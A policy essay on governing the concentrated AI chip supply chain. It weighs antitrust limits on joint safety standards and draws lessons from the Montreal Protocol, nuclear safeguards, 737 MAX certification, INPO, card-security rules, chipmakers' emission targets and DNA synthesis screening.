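If every accelerator carries the same security mechanism, one mistake in it affects them all, and certification can miss it. Nemec, Sýs and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that security chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys, although products containing the faulty code had passed recognised security certifications. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. Sastry and colleagues have warned about a comparable flaw in a mechanism that lets a regulator switch off chips remotely. Such a flaw could let an attacker shut down data centres in many countries at once.

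A standard can reduce this risk by specifying a result and letting each designer build its own mechanism. If any one design has a 2% chance of a serious flaw (another invented figure), a shared design carries a 2% chance that every chip has the flaw. With five independent designs, the chance that all five have a serious flaw falls to about three in a billion, but the chance that at least one does rises to almost 10%, and the regulator has five mechanisms to test. The designs would also not be fully independent, because TSMC would probably fabricate most of them.

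### When a joint standard becomes unlawful

A government can order every chip designer to include the same security circuit, and the designers don't break competition law by obeying. They risk breaking it if they agree on the requirement among themselves.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains the two tests that courts apply. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge restraints that accompany a legitimate collaboration under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. A shared method for testing chips would normally fall under the rule of reason. A pact among accelerator makers to produce fewer chips would risk being judged illegal *per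 se*, and Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument could then save it.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be the harm.

Joint refusals to supply are also legally risky, which limits how far suppliers can act as gatekeepers on their own initiative. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), gas utilities refused to supply gas for burners that lacked a trade association's seal of approval. One manufacturer complained that its competitors influenced the association's tests, and the Supreme Court held that these facts, if proved, would violate the Sherman Act. Cloud providers that jointly cut off a developer could face a similar claim. Each provider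 may generally choose its own customers, however, and a legal duty to refuse would remove the need for an agreement between providers.

American law partly protects competitors that cooperate from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research, joint production and the work of standards bodies under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount, if the participants notify the government. Courts also protect rivals that lobby together for a law. Federal guidelines once included a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members held no more than 20% of the market, but the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The agencies began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and had issued none by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

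Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the gain, restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is normally lawful if anyone may take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and nobody is obliged to comply. A safety standard that binds every member is not voluntary, so it needs a full assessment. A separate EU exemption for joint research applies to competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. A limit like this excludes the large firms that make a hardware standard effective.

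A common standard can also discourage firms from exceeding it. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust systems, then agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warns in the same article that AI companies could face a similar charge if they agreed to hold back safety measures.

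### The dispute over a legal shield

AI developers, though not chipmakers, brought these questions to public attention in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His plan includes common standards among developers in democratic countries, which Holland & Knight notes could extend to limits on training compute. Amodei also asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

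Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful pact when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but say it is illegal for rivals to agree to do so.

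The lawsuit illustrates the best argument for a shield. Officials can promise not to prosecute, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that such guidance covers only the agencies' own enforcement. A court may find it persuasive in a private case, but only a statute can create a new exemption. A company that risks triple damages may therefore avoid even useful cooperation. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law already allows enough cooperation. According to Clubic, he believes that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that existing doctrine protects restrictions secondary to a legitimate collaboration.

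Opponents of an antitrust exemption fear that it would protect incumbents. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned firms writing the rules. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed one but saw value in official guidance, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

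The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of cooperation. A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect only information sharing about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Developers have also sought a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

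The case for a new antitrust exemption is weak for sharing threat information. In 2014 the antitrust agencies declared that properly designed sharing of technical data on cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and chip designers that warn each other about security flaws would be doing much the same. Agreements on the amount of compute or the date of a release restrict what competitors produce, so they have the greatest need for an exemption, but they are also where an exemption could most easily hide a cartel. If a government set the limit itself, the companies would not need to agree on one. Stanley Woodward, who was then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any AI developer with a specific concern, and Mondaq notes that the department is considering new guidance.

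## Rules that governments set for industries with few producers

Governments have regulated concentrated industries before, and several proposals for AI copy the institutions they built. The main models are the treaty that ended the production of ozone-depleting gases, the controls on nuclear exports, and the certification of airliners. In each case few companies made the products, but only the gas makers had a replacement to sell, and governments did not always agree about the danger. The cases therefore help to show what concentration achieves without a replacement product or agreement about the danger.

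### The makers of ozone-depleting gases

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the industry, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). The American company DuPont alone had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

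DuPont resisted regulation of CFCs for more than a decade. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also asked for delay and warned of the cost to the economy. American consumers turned against CFC spray cans, and the government banned most of them. That left producers with too much capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for over ten years. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified a substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. It then stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not pay more while CFCs were legal.

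In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFCs, which broke the industry's united opposition (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). In March 1988 it promised to stop producing them altogether. Its executives said they had simply followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe think commercial interest mattered at least as much. DuPont expected strict American rules in any case, and preferred a treaty that would also bind its European competitors. Only large chemical companies could make the substitutes, which were projected to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. But there would be no market for the substitutes until governments restricted CFCs.

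The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised members to halve their production of CFCs by the end of the century. Members tightened the treaty repeatedly as the science became firmer and substitutes became available, according to NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Each government reports its own production, imports and exports every year, and no international inspectors visit the factories. A committee of members reviews suspected breaches. It usually offers help and sets a deadline, but the members can also suspend a country's rights under the treaty.

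The producers sped up the change and influenced its direction. Thirteen of them jointly tested the toxicity and environmental effects of substitutes while competing to sell them. Falkner writes that governments never seriously considered doing this research themselves, so they depended on the companies to learn how fast a phase-out could go. Governments' negotiating positions came to reflect their own producers' investments. DuPont was expanding production of HCFCs, substitutes that still did some damage to ozone, and the United States wanted to keep them in use longer. The British company ICI had moved faster into chlorine-free HFCs, and most European governments pressed for an earlier end to HCFCs.

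The results are good. A United Nations scientific assessment in 2022 expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Even atmospheric HCFCs have begun to decline, by about three-quarters of a percentage point so far, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. But HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and members had to add limits on them in 2016. Two years later, air samples showed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted. Air samples revealed this illegal production when the members' own reports had not, but a hidden AI data centre leaves no comparable trace in the air.

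### Why the trade ban brought countries in

The protocol also banned members from buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later from selling CFCs to them. This stopped producers from moving to a non-member country and exporting from there. The economist Scott Barrett argues that it also gave countries a stronger incentive to join. An intact ozone layer is a shared benefit of the kind Olson described, so each country is tempted to let others pay to protect it. Under the ban, a country that stayed out lost CFC trade with members, and that loss grew as more countries joined.

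A simplified version of the argument shows how this works. Suppose there are N equal countries. Phasing out CFCs costs each of them c and brings it a benefit of b, which is less than c. Trade with any one country is worth g, and the ban stops all trade between members and non-members. If z other countries have joined, one more gains by joining when:

b − c + g[z − (N − 1 − z)] > 0

The term in brackets is the number of members the country can now trade with, minus the number of non-members it can no longer trade with. Take 20 countries with the invented values c = 10, b = 2 and g = 1. Joining pays if at least 14 others have joined. If fewer have, members do better by leaving. If trade is worth only 0.2 per country (g = 0.2), joining never pays, even when all 19 others are members.

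Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking a treaty to trade creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. The threat of trade restrictions was not enough for poorer countries. India was planning to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Wealthy members set up a fund in 1990 to cover poorer countries' costs, and India joined two years later.

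A trade ban also has to be credible. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that governments would carry out very harsh trade restrictions to protect the climate. His example of a treaty without an effective penalty is the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its Kyoto target, and its government had given up on meeting the target.

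### Treaties on the production of AI chips

Some advocates of a treaty on advanced AI want its members to sell AI chips freely to one another and to no one else. Members would monitor the fabrication of AI processors and high-bandwidth memory, packaging plants, server assembly and sales of EUV lithography machines. Sales of chipmaking machines would face stricter limits, even among members, because a chip is out of date within a few years, whereas a country could join, build a factory, leave the treaty and go on producing for much longer. If monitoring could not prevent smuggling, the fallback would be to stop making AI chips altogether, which would also mean giving up their harmless uses.

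Concentration makes Barrett's tipping point easier to reach, because a few countries matter far more than the rest. If the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all joined, a country without its own chip industry would lose almost all access to new advanced chips by staying out, however few others had joined. But a refusal by any of the five would do equally great damage. Without the Netherlands, for instance, non-members could still buy EUV machines. Exclusion would also hurt China less than most countries, because Huawei already supplies more of China's compute than Nvidia does.

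The chip industry has less reason to cooperate than CFC makers did. DuPont gave up a product that earned it little and replaced it with more expensive ones, whereas a limit on the number of accelerators would cut into Nvidia's main business and leave it with no substitute to sell. CFCs were also a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so buyers accepted more expensive substitutes. Accelerators are one of the largest costs of an AI data centre, so its owner would notice a higher price.

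A compulsory security feature would meet less resistance than a limit on the number of chips sold, because Nvidia could sell the improved chip to the same customers. Maxwell and Briscoe advise regulators to look for companies that stand to gain from a rule and to form coalitions of "the green and the greedy". In AI hardware, this might be a chip designer whose products already have the required feature.

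Negotiators in Montreal also had a clearer target, since they could list the gases to be controlled. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* attributes the protocol's success partly to an easily understood harm, such as skin cancer, and to strong scientific agreement about its cause. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, find that most proposed AI treaties would regulate models above a threshold of training compute, but the suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Some proposals would let a joint international laboratory build models above a second, higher limit, and some would forbid all development above a third.

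### Nuclear suppliers and inspectors

More companies make nuclear equipment than make advanced chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls "dual-use" goods, which can be used in both ordinary industry and a weapons programme. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

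The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It now has 48 member governments and keeps two lists. The "trigger list" covers reactors, fuel and other items made specifically for nuclear use, and exporting them triggers a demand for international inspection. The second list covers dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. Each government licenses its own exporters. When one member refuses a sale, the others are expected not to make the sale instead, but the group has no inspectors and cannot punish a member that does.

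The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does the inspecting. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards, a system of records, measurements and visits that shows whether nuclear material has gone missing. Members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to such countries only under those safeguards. For each plant, inspectors calculate:

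material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A nuclear plant's records rarely match its measured stock of plutonium exactly, because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. In a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms. The IAEA considers eight kilograms enough for a first bomb. AI accelerators are easier to account for because they can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers. A registry of chips should balance exactly, although it would not show what each chip was computing.

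If the IAEA finds a country in breach, it can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The process is slow, and any of the five permanent members can block it.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Safeguards were only part of the reason, because alliances, the cost of a weapons programme and pressure from the superpowers also held countries back. Iraq ran a secret programme until 1991 while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that agreed. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In 2008 the suppliers, under American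 pressure, exempted India from their rule that customers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities.

### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

Belfield proposes an AI counterpart to each half of the nuclear system. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check compliance and help countries share in the benefits of AI, as the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country refused chips could regain access by meeting the standards.

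The agreement would develop in four stages, beginning with a registry of advanced chips, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next, companies would document every transfer, and random audits would check the records. If a chip disappeared, the last company to have held it would be responsible. Members would then require security features in the chips, and would finally cut off countries that stayed outside the agency. Belfield expects this threat to be effective because advanced chips are hard to stockpile and a developer that loses access to new generations soon falls behind.

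Belfield identifies three main objections that critics raise to the nuclear comparison: governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on AI, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA has failed. He answers the last by noting that most assessments rate the agency as successful. The record above supports him if success means slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, but not if it means finding every secret programme.

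He replies to the second objection that inspectors can detect the large data centres used for training. Detecting these centres does not help with copies of a trained model. Nobody can copy enriched uranium, so a country that wants more bombs has to obtain more material, which gives inspectors another chance to catch it.

The objection about agreement is the hardest to answer. Belfield says the leading governments already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and expects tests of new models to show how serious the threat is. Scholefield and colleagues are less confident in those tests. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's results, and in 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute said its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

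Belfield also thinks that China would probably not belong to the agency at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. This weakens the comparison considerably, because the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the NPT despite their distrust, as both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. An agreement among American allies against China would be closer to CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might also resent a system in which others decided how many chips they could buy, much as many countries resent the NPT for allowing five states to keep nuclear weapons.

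Nuclear control has had considerable success in an industry with dozens of manufacturers and no substitute for the controlled material. Belfield's registry would be cheaper and more complete than its nuclear equivalent because there would be fewer companies to inspect, but the superpowers' common interest helped the NPT more than the number of suppliers did.

He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. The IAEA had no model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. At the 2025 rate of growth, the world's stock of AI chips triples in a year.

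### Airliners and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make nearly all the world's large airliners. Before airlines can fly a new model, the aviation authority in the manufacturer's home country must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer has to show, through calculations and tests, that the design meets published safety requirements. The authority also checks that the factory builds each aircraft to the approved design. Authorities in other countries usually accept most of this work after a shorter review, so the manufacturer does not have to repeat every test in every country. Any authority can ground an aircraft it considers unsafe.

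Flying has become far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline safety* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed, so the figures do not measure the effect of certification alone.

The worst recent failure of aircraft certification involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing equipped the plane with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

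The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. A US House committee that investigated the crashes described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but none told the regulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to present the MAX as very similar to the previous model.

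The small number of producers made matters worse in two ways. Boeing was under pressure to respond quickly to a successful new Airbus model, and airlines that lost confidence in the MAX could not easily switch, because Airbus had years of orders to fill. Boeing settled a criminal case in 2021 for $2.5 billion. The fine was less than a tenth of that, and most of the rest was compensation to airlines.

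Other regulators had relied on the FAA's approval. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX first, the European Union followed a day later, and the United States the day after that. Congress then gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on its behalf. The FAA also took over the final safety sign-off of each new MAX, but in September 2025 it handed part of that task back to Boeing.

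### Certifying countries instead of companies

Aviation has a further layer of checks, which *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes copying. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 members, audits governments rather than airlines or manufacturers. It checks whether each country supervises its aviation industry properly, then publishes the results. Only ICAO's members can punish a country that falls short. The FAA, for example, can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that the country's supervision does not meet ICAO standards.

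Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries in the same way. To qualify, a country would have to require licences for three activities: developing or deploying models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, running a company that trains with large amounts of compute, and operating a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre operators would have to account for every such chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. The figures are illustrative and already look low. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took 20 times as many operations as the suggested threshold.

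Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. The organisation could also make these restrictions a condition of certification. Each country would then have to enforce them to keep its own access to the market, so nobody would need to organise punishment. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. They concede that countries would find it harder to agree on a system with this condition, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

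The restriction on imports would be difficult to enforce. A customs officer can identify a foreign aircraft, but cannot see whether an engineer designed a machine part with an uncertified AI model. Barrett describes the same problem with carbon tariffs, because making two identical products can cause very different emissions. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, and decided that this was impractical. A ban on exporting advanced chips would be far easier to enforce, because they are physical goods from few suppliers.

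Trager and colleagues argue for certifying countries, with each government supervising its own companies, because international inspectors inside a leading AI company might learn how to build its models and pass that knowledge on. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies for it. Trager and colleagues also note that the great powers have similar interests in aviation safety and nuclear power but partly conflicting ones in AI, and might use inspections to spy on one another.

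The 737 MAX shows the weakness of auditing national regulators. The FAA was among the most respected aviation regulators in the world, but an audit of American supervision did not have to examine MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. The countries most likely to pass an AI audit have the largest AI companies. Their regulators depend most on those companies for technical knowledge, and these countries have the most to lose economically by restraining them.

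A country could protect itself by checking the work of foreign companies as well as that of foreign governments, which Trager and colleagues allow for. For hardware, a regulator in Europe might test a new Nvidia accelerator before accepting American approval of its security features. Concentration would help because the regulator would have only a few designs a year to examine, but it would need engineers who could find a flaw that the designer had missed or kept quiet about.

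Those engineers would also have fewer failures to learn from. An airliner crash is obvious, and investigators publish the cause so that the whole industry can correct it. A company may not know that its model weights have been stolen, and if it finds out, it has reasons not to disclose the theft.

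## Rules that concentrated industries set for themselves

Companies sometimes write rules for their own industry, either before a government does or to go beyond the law. A private body can't imprison anyone, so it needs other ways to enforce its rules. A network can exclude companies that break them, as Visa can stop a shop from taking its cards. Insurers can charge careless companies more, and large buyers can require certification. Where companies inspect one another, executives may fear getting a poor grade in front of their peers. Companies may also keep their promises because they expect legislators to act if they don't. American nuclear operators, card networks, chipmakers and DNA manufacturers have relied on different combinations of these pressures, with very different results.

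### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The owners of American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since, according to INPO's account in a report by the federal regulator, the NRC. INPO now has 22 members.

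An INPO team that includes engineers from other companies visits each plant about every two years. It checks the plant against standards in 15 areas, and these standards often exceed federal requirements. INPO then gives the plant a numerical rating and checks that the owner corrects any weaknesses. It keeps the reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly. If an owner doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) notes that it had never needed to do so, but that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance.

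INPO shares its reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' collective insurer, and they affect what members pay. The federal Price-Anderson Act also makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own liability insurance covers. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made the owners realise they were insuring each other.

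Invented figures can illustrate why this gives each owner a reason to pay for inspections at other companies. Suppose each of the 22 members has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and any accident costs every other member $1 billion in contributions, lost output and new regulation. A member's expected loss from the other companies' accidents is 21 × 0.001 × $1 billion, or $21 million a year. If inspections halve the risk, each member saves $10.5 million a year, compared with the average of $5 million per member in INPO's real budget of about $110 million.

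The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the owners' belief that an accident at one plant could finish the whole industry. He describes annual meetings at which chief executives saw how their plants compared with everyone else's, and he thinks embarrassment was a strong motive, though not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a severe criticism of its management, and the top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the regulator's backing.

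The plants now run far more reliably. INPO reported in 2007 that a typical plant had produced 63% of its maximum output in the early 1980s, while the median had since risen above 91%. Automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen from six a year to none at most plants, and workers' collective radiation dose by a factor of seven. These figures are INPO's own and don't separate its effect from that of stricter federal rules or better management. Jeff Place of INPO gives the plants' own staff most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

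Inspectors also missed at least one serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant.

### Card security rules for millions of shops

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The main card companies published it in December 2004. Two years later American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded a council to maintain it. The standard has twelve main requirements, including encrypting card data, restricting access to it and testing systems regularly.

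The council writes the standard, but the card companies enforce it through banks. Visa has no contract with most merchants, so it fines the bank that handles a merchant's card payments, and the bank recovers the money from the merchant. After a breach at the American shoe retailer Genesco, Visa collected about $13 million this way, and Genesco sued to get it back. A merchant can also lose the right to take cards, which few could survive. A merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs an annual assessment, usually by an outside firm that it hires. Most smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire.

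Five companies have therefore imposed one standard on millions of others across many countries, but getting those businesses to keep to it has been harder. Verizon, whose consultants carry out assessments, publishes the share of organisations that still met every requirement when it checked them between annual assessments. The share was 55.4% in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. Verizon's clients are not a random sample. Most had prepared for assessments before, so small shops probably do worse.

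Some companies suffered large breaches soon after passing the card industry's security assessment. The payment processor Heartland passed in April 2008, and in January 2009 it disclosed that hackers had stolen data on some 130 million cards. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies but restored it within months. Target passed in September 2013, two months before thieves began to copy 40 million card numbers from its tills. Card companies and assessors have often replied that no breached company was fully compliant at the time of the attack. This claim is hard to test because investigators who search a large network after a theft will nearly always find some requirement that it failed to meet.

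A change in who paid for fraud had a clearer effect. In October 2015 the card networks made American shops liable for counterfeit-card fraud if the customer's card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had upgraded. Some criminals moved to online purchases, where the chip doesn't prevent fraud. Still, a chip reader stays in place once installed, while a shop that passes a security assessment can neglect its passwords the following week. That is a reason to build a security feature into an accelerator rather than ask its owner to follow a procedure.

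### Chipmakers' limit on greenhouse gases

The chip industry has also regulated itself. Chipmakers use perfluorocarbons (PFCs), which are potent greenhouse gases, to etch circuits and clean equipment. Governments included PFCs in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, so chipmakers could expect legal limits. In April 1999 the members of the World Semiconductor Council, the industry associations of the main chipmaking regions, agreed to cut PFC emissions to at least 10% below their 1995 level by the end of 2010, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Korean and Taiwanese companies had used hardly any PFCs in 1995, so they needed later baselines.

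The members easily beat the target. Emissions fell by 32%, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011). The Japanese electronics association JEITA puts Japan's cut at 50.6% and attributes it partly to equipment that destroys the gases before they leave the factory. The council could not fine a company that fell behind. The target was collective, so Japan's large cut could make up for a smaller one elsewhere.

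The EPA also helped companies identify technologies that reduced emissions and made production more efficient from 1996 to 2010, according to the agency's *Semiconductor Industry*. Much of the early reduction in emissions came from chemical vapour deposition, a group of processes that lay thin films on the wafer.

For 2020 the council changed its measure to emissions per area of wafer. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Etch abatement needed to meet WSC goals*, it expected 0.22 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per square centimetre, 30% below the 2010 rate, and called for the best available practices at new factories. Total emissions can still rise under such a target if production grows enough. With a 30% lower rate, they rise if the area of wafers produced grows by more than 43% (1/0.7 = 1.43). European chipmakers, however, cut their total emissions by 42% between 2010 and 2020,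 according to Electronic Specifier's *European fluorinated greenhouse gas emissions cut by 42%* (2021).

Measurement was a weakness. Partway through the decade, the council published figures showing a slight rise in the emission rate. One region then found that its data were wrong, and the corrected figures showed a fall of 7.1% since 2010, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *GAMS Outcomes*. The American association was also about to adopt the EPA's reporting method, which would probably make its emissions look higher than the other regions' method would.

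Production outside the member regions posed another problem. EPA (2016) describes chipmaking moving towards China, Malaysia and Singapore, which changed where the gases were emitted. China's association later joined the council, and the 2020 programme covered members' factories in other countries, but not companies with no link to a member association.

### Screening orders for dangerous DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a risk much closer to that of AI chips, because a single malicious customer could do great harm. Scientists send these companies a genetic sequence and receive the molecule by post, so someone could order parts of a deadly virus. In 2009, five manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The consortium has long estimated that its members have about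 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but no independent body has verified the figure.

The consortium can expel a member, but an expelled company could keep selling. Screening costs money, and a false alarm can delay an order while a biologist examines it, so a company outside the consortium can be cheaper and faster.

Rules that cover 80% of a market also protect the public less in DNA synthesis than in chipmaking. If chipmakers with 80% of PFC emissions cut theirs, they achieve 80% of the possible benefit. But a person looking for a pathogen's genes needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, however small. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) distinguishes shared benefits that depend on everyone's total effort from those that depend on the weakest contributor. DNA screening is close to the second kind, like a flood wall that is only as good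 as its lowest section.

Even companies that screen orders can miss disguised ones. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers, including members of the consortium, by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with simple disguises, such as harmless DNA attached to the fragments. Thirty-six suppliers sent them. The sales were legal because American controls on dangerous agents did not cover such fragments. Nobody had been routinely testing suppliers this way, whereas INPO's visiting teams regularly check reactors.

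Governments have been slow to turn the voluntary system into law. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that would require federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but the government missed that deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that would make screening compulsory, and American senators introduced a bill with a similar aim early in 2026. A rule tied to federal grants would reach many university laboratories but not privately funded buyers. Covering those buyers would require a legal duty on suppliers, which would apply only in countries that adopted it.

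### The White House accord of September 2026

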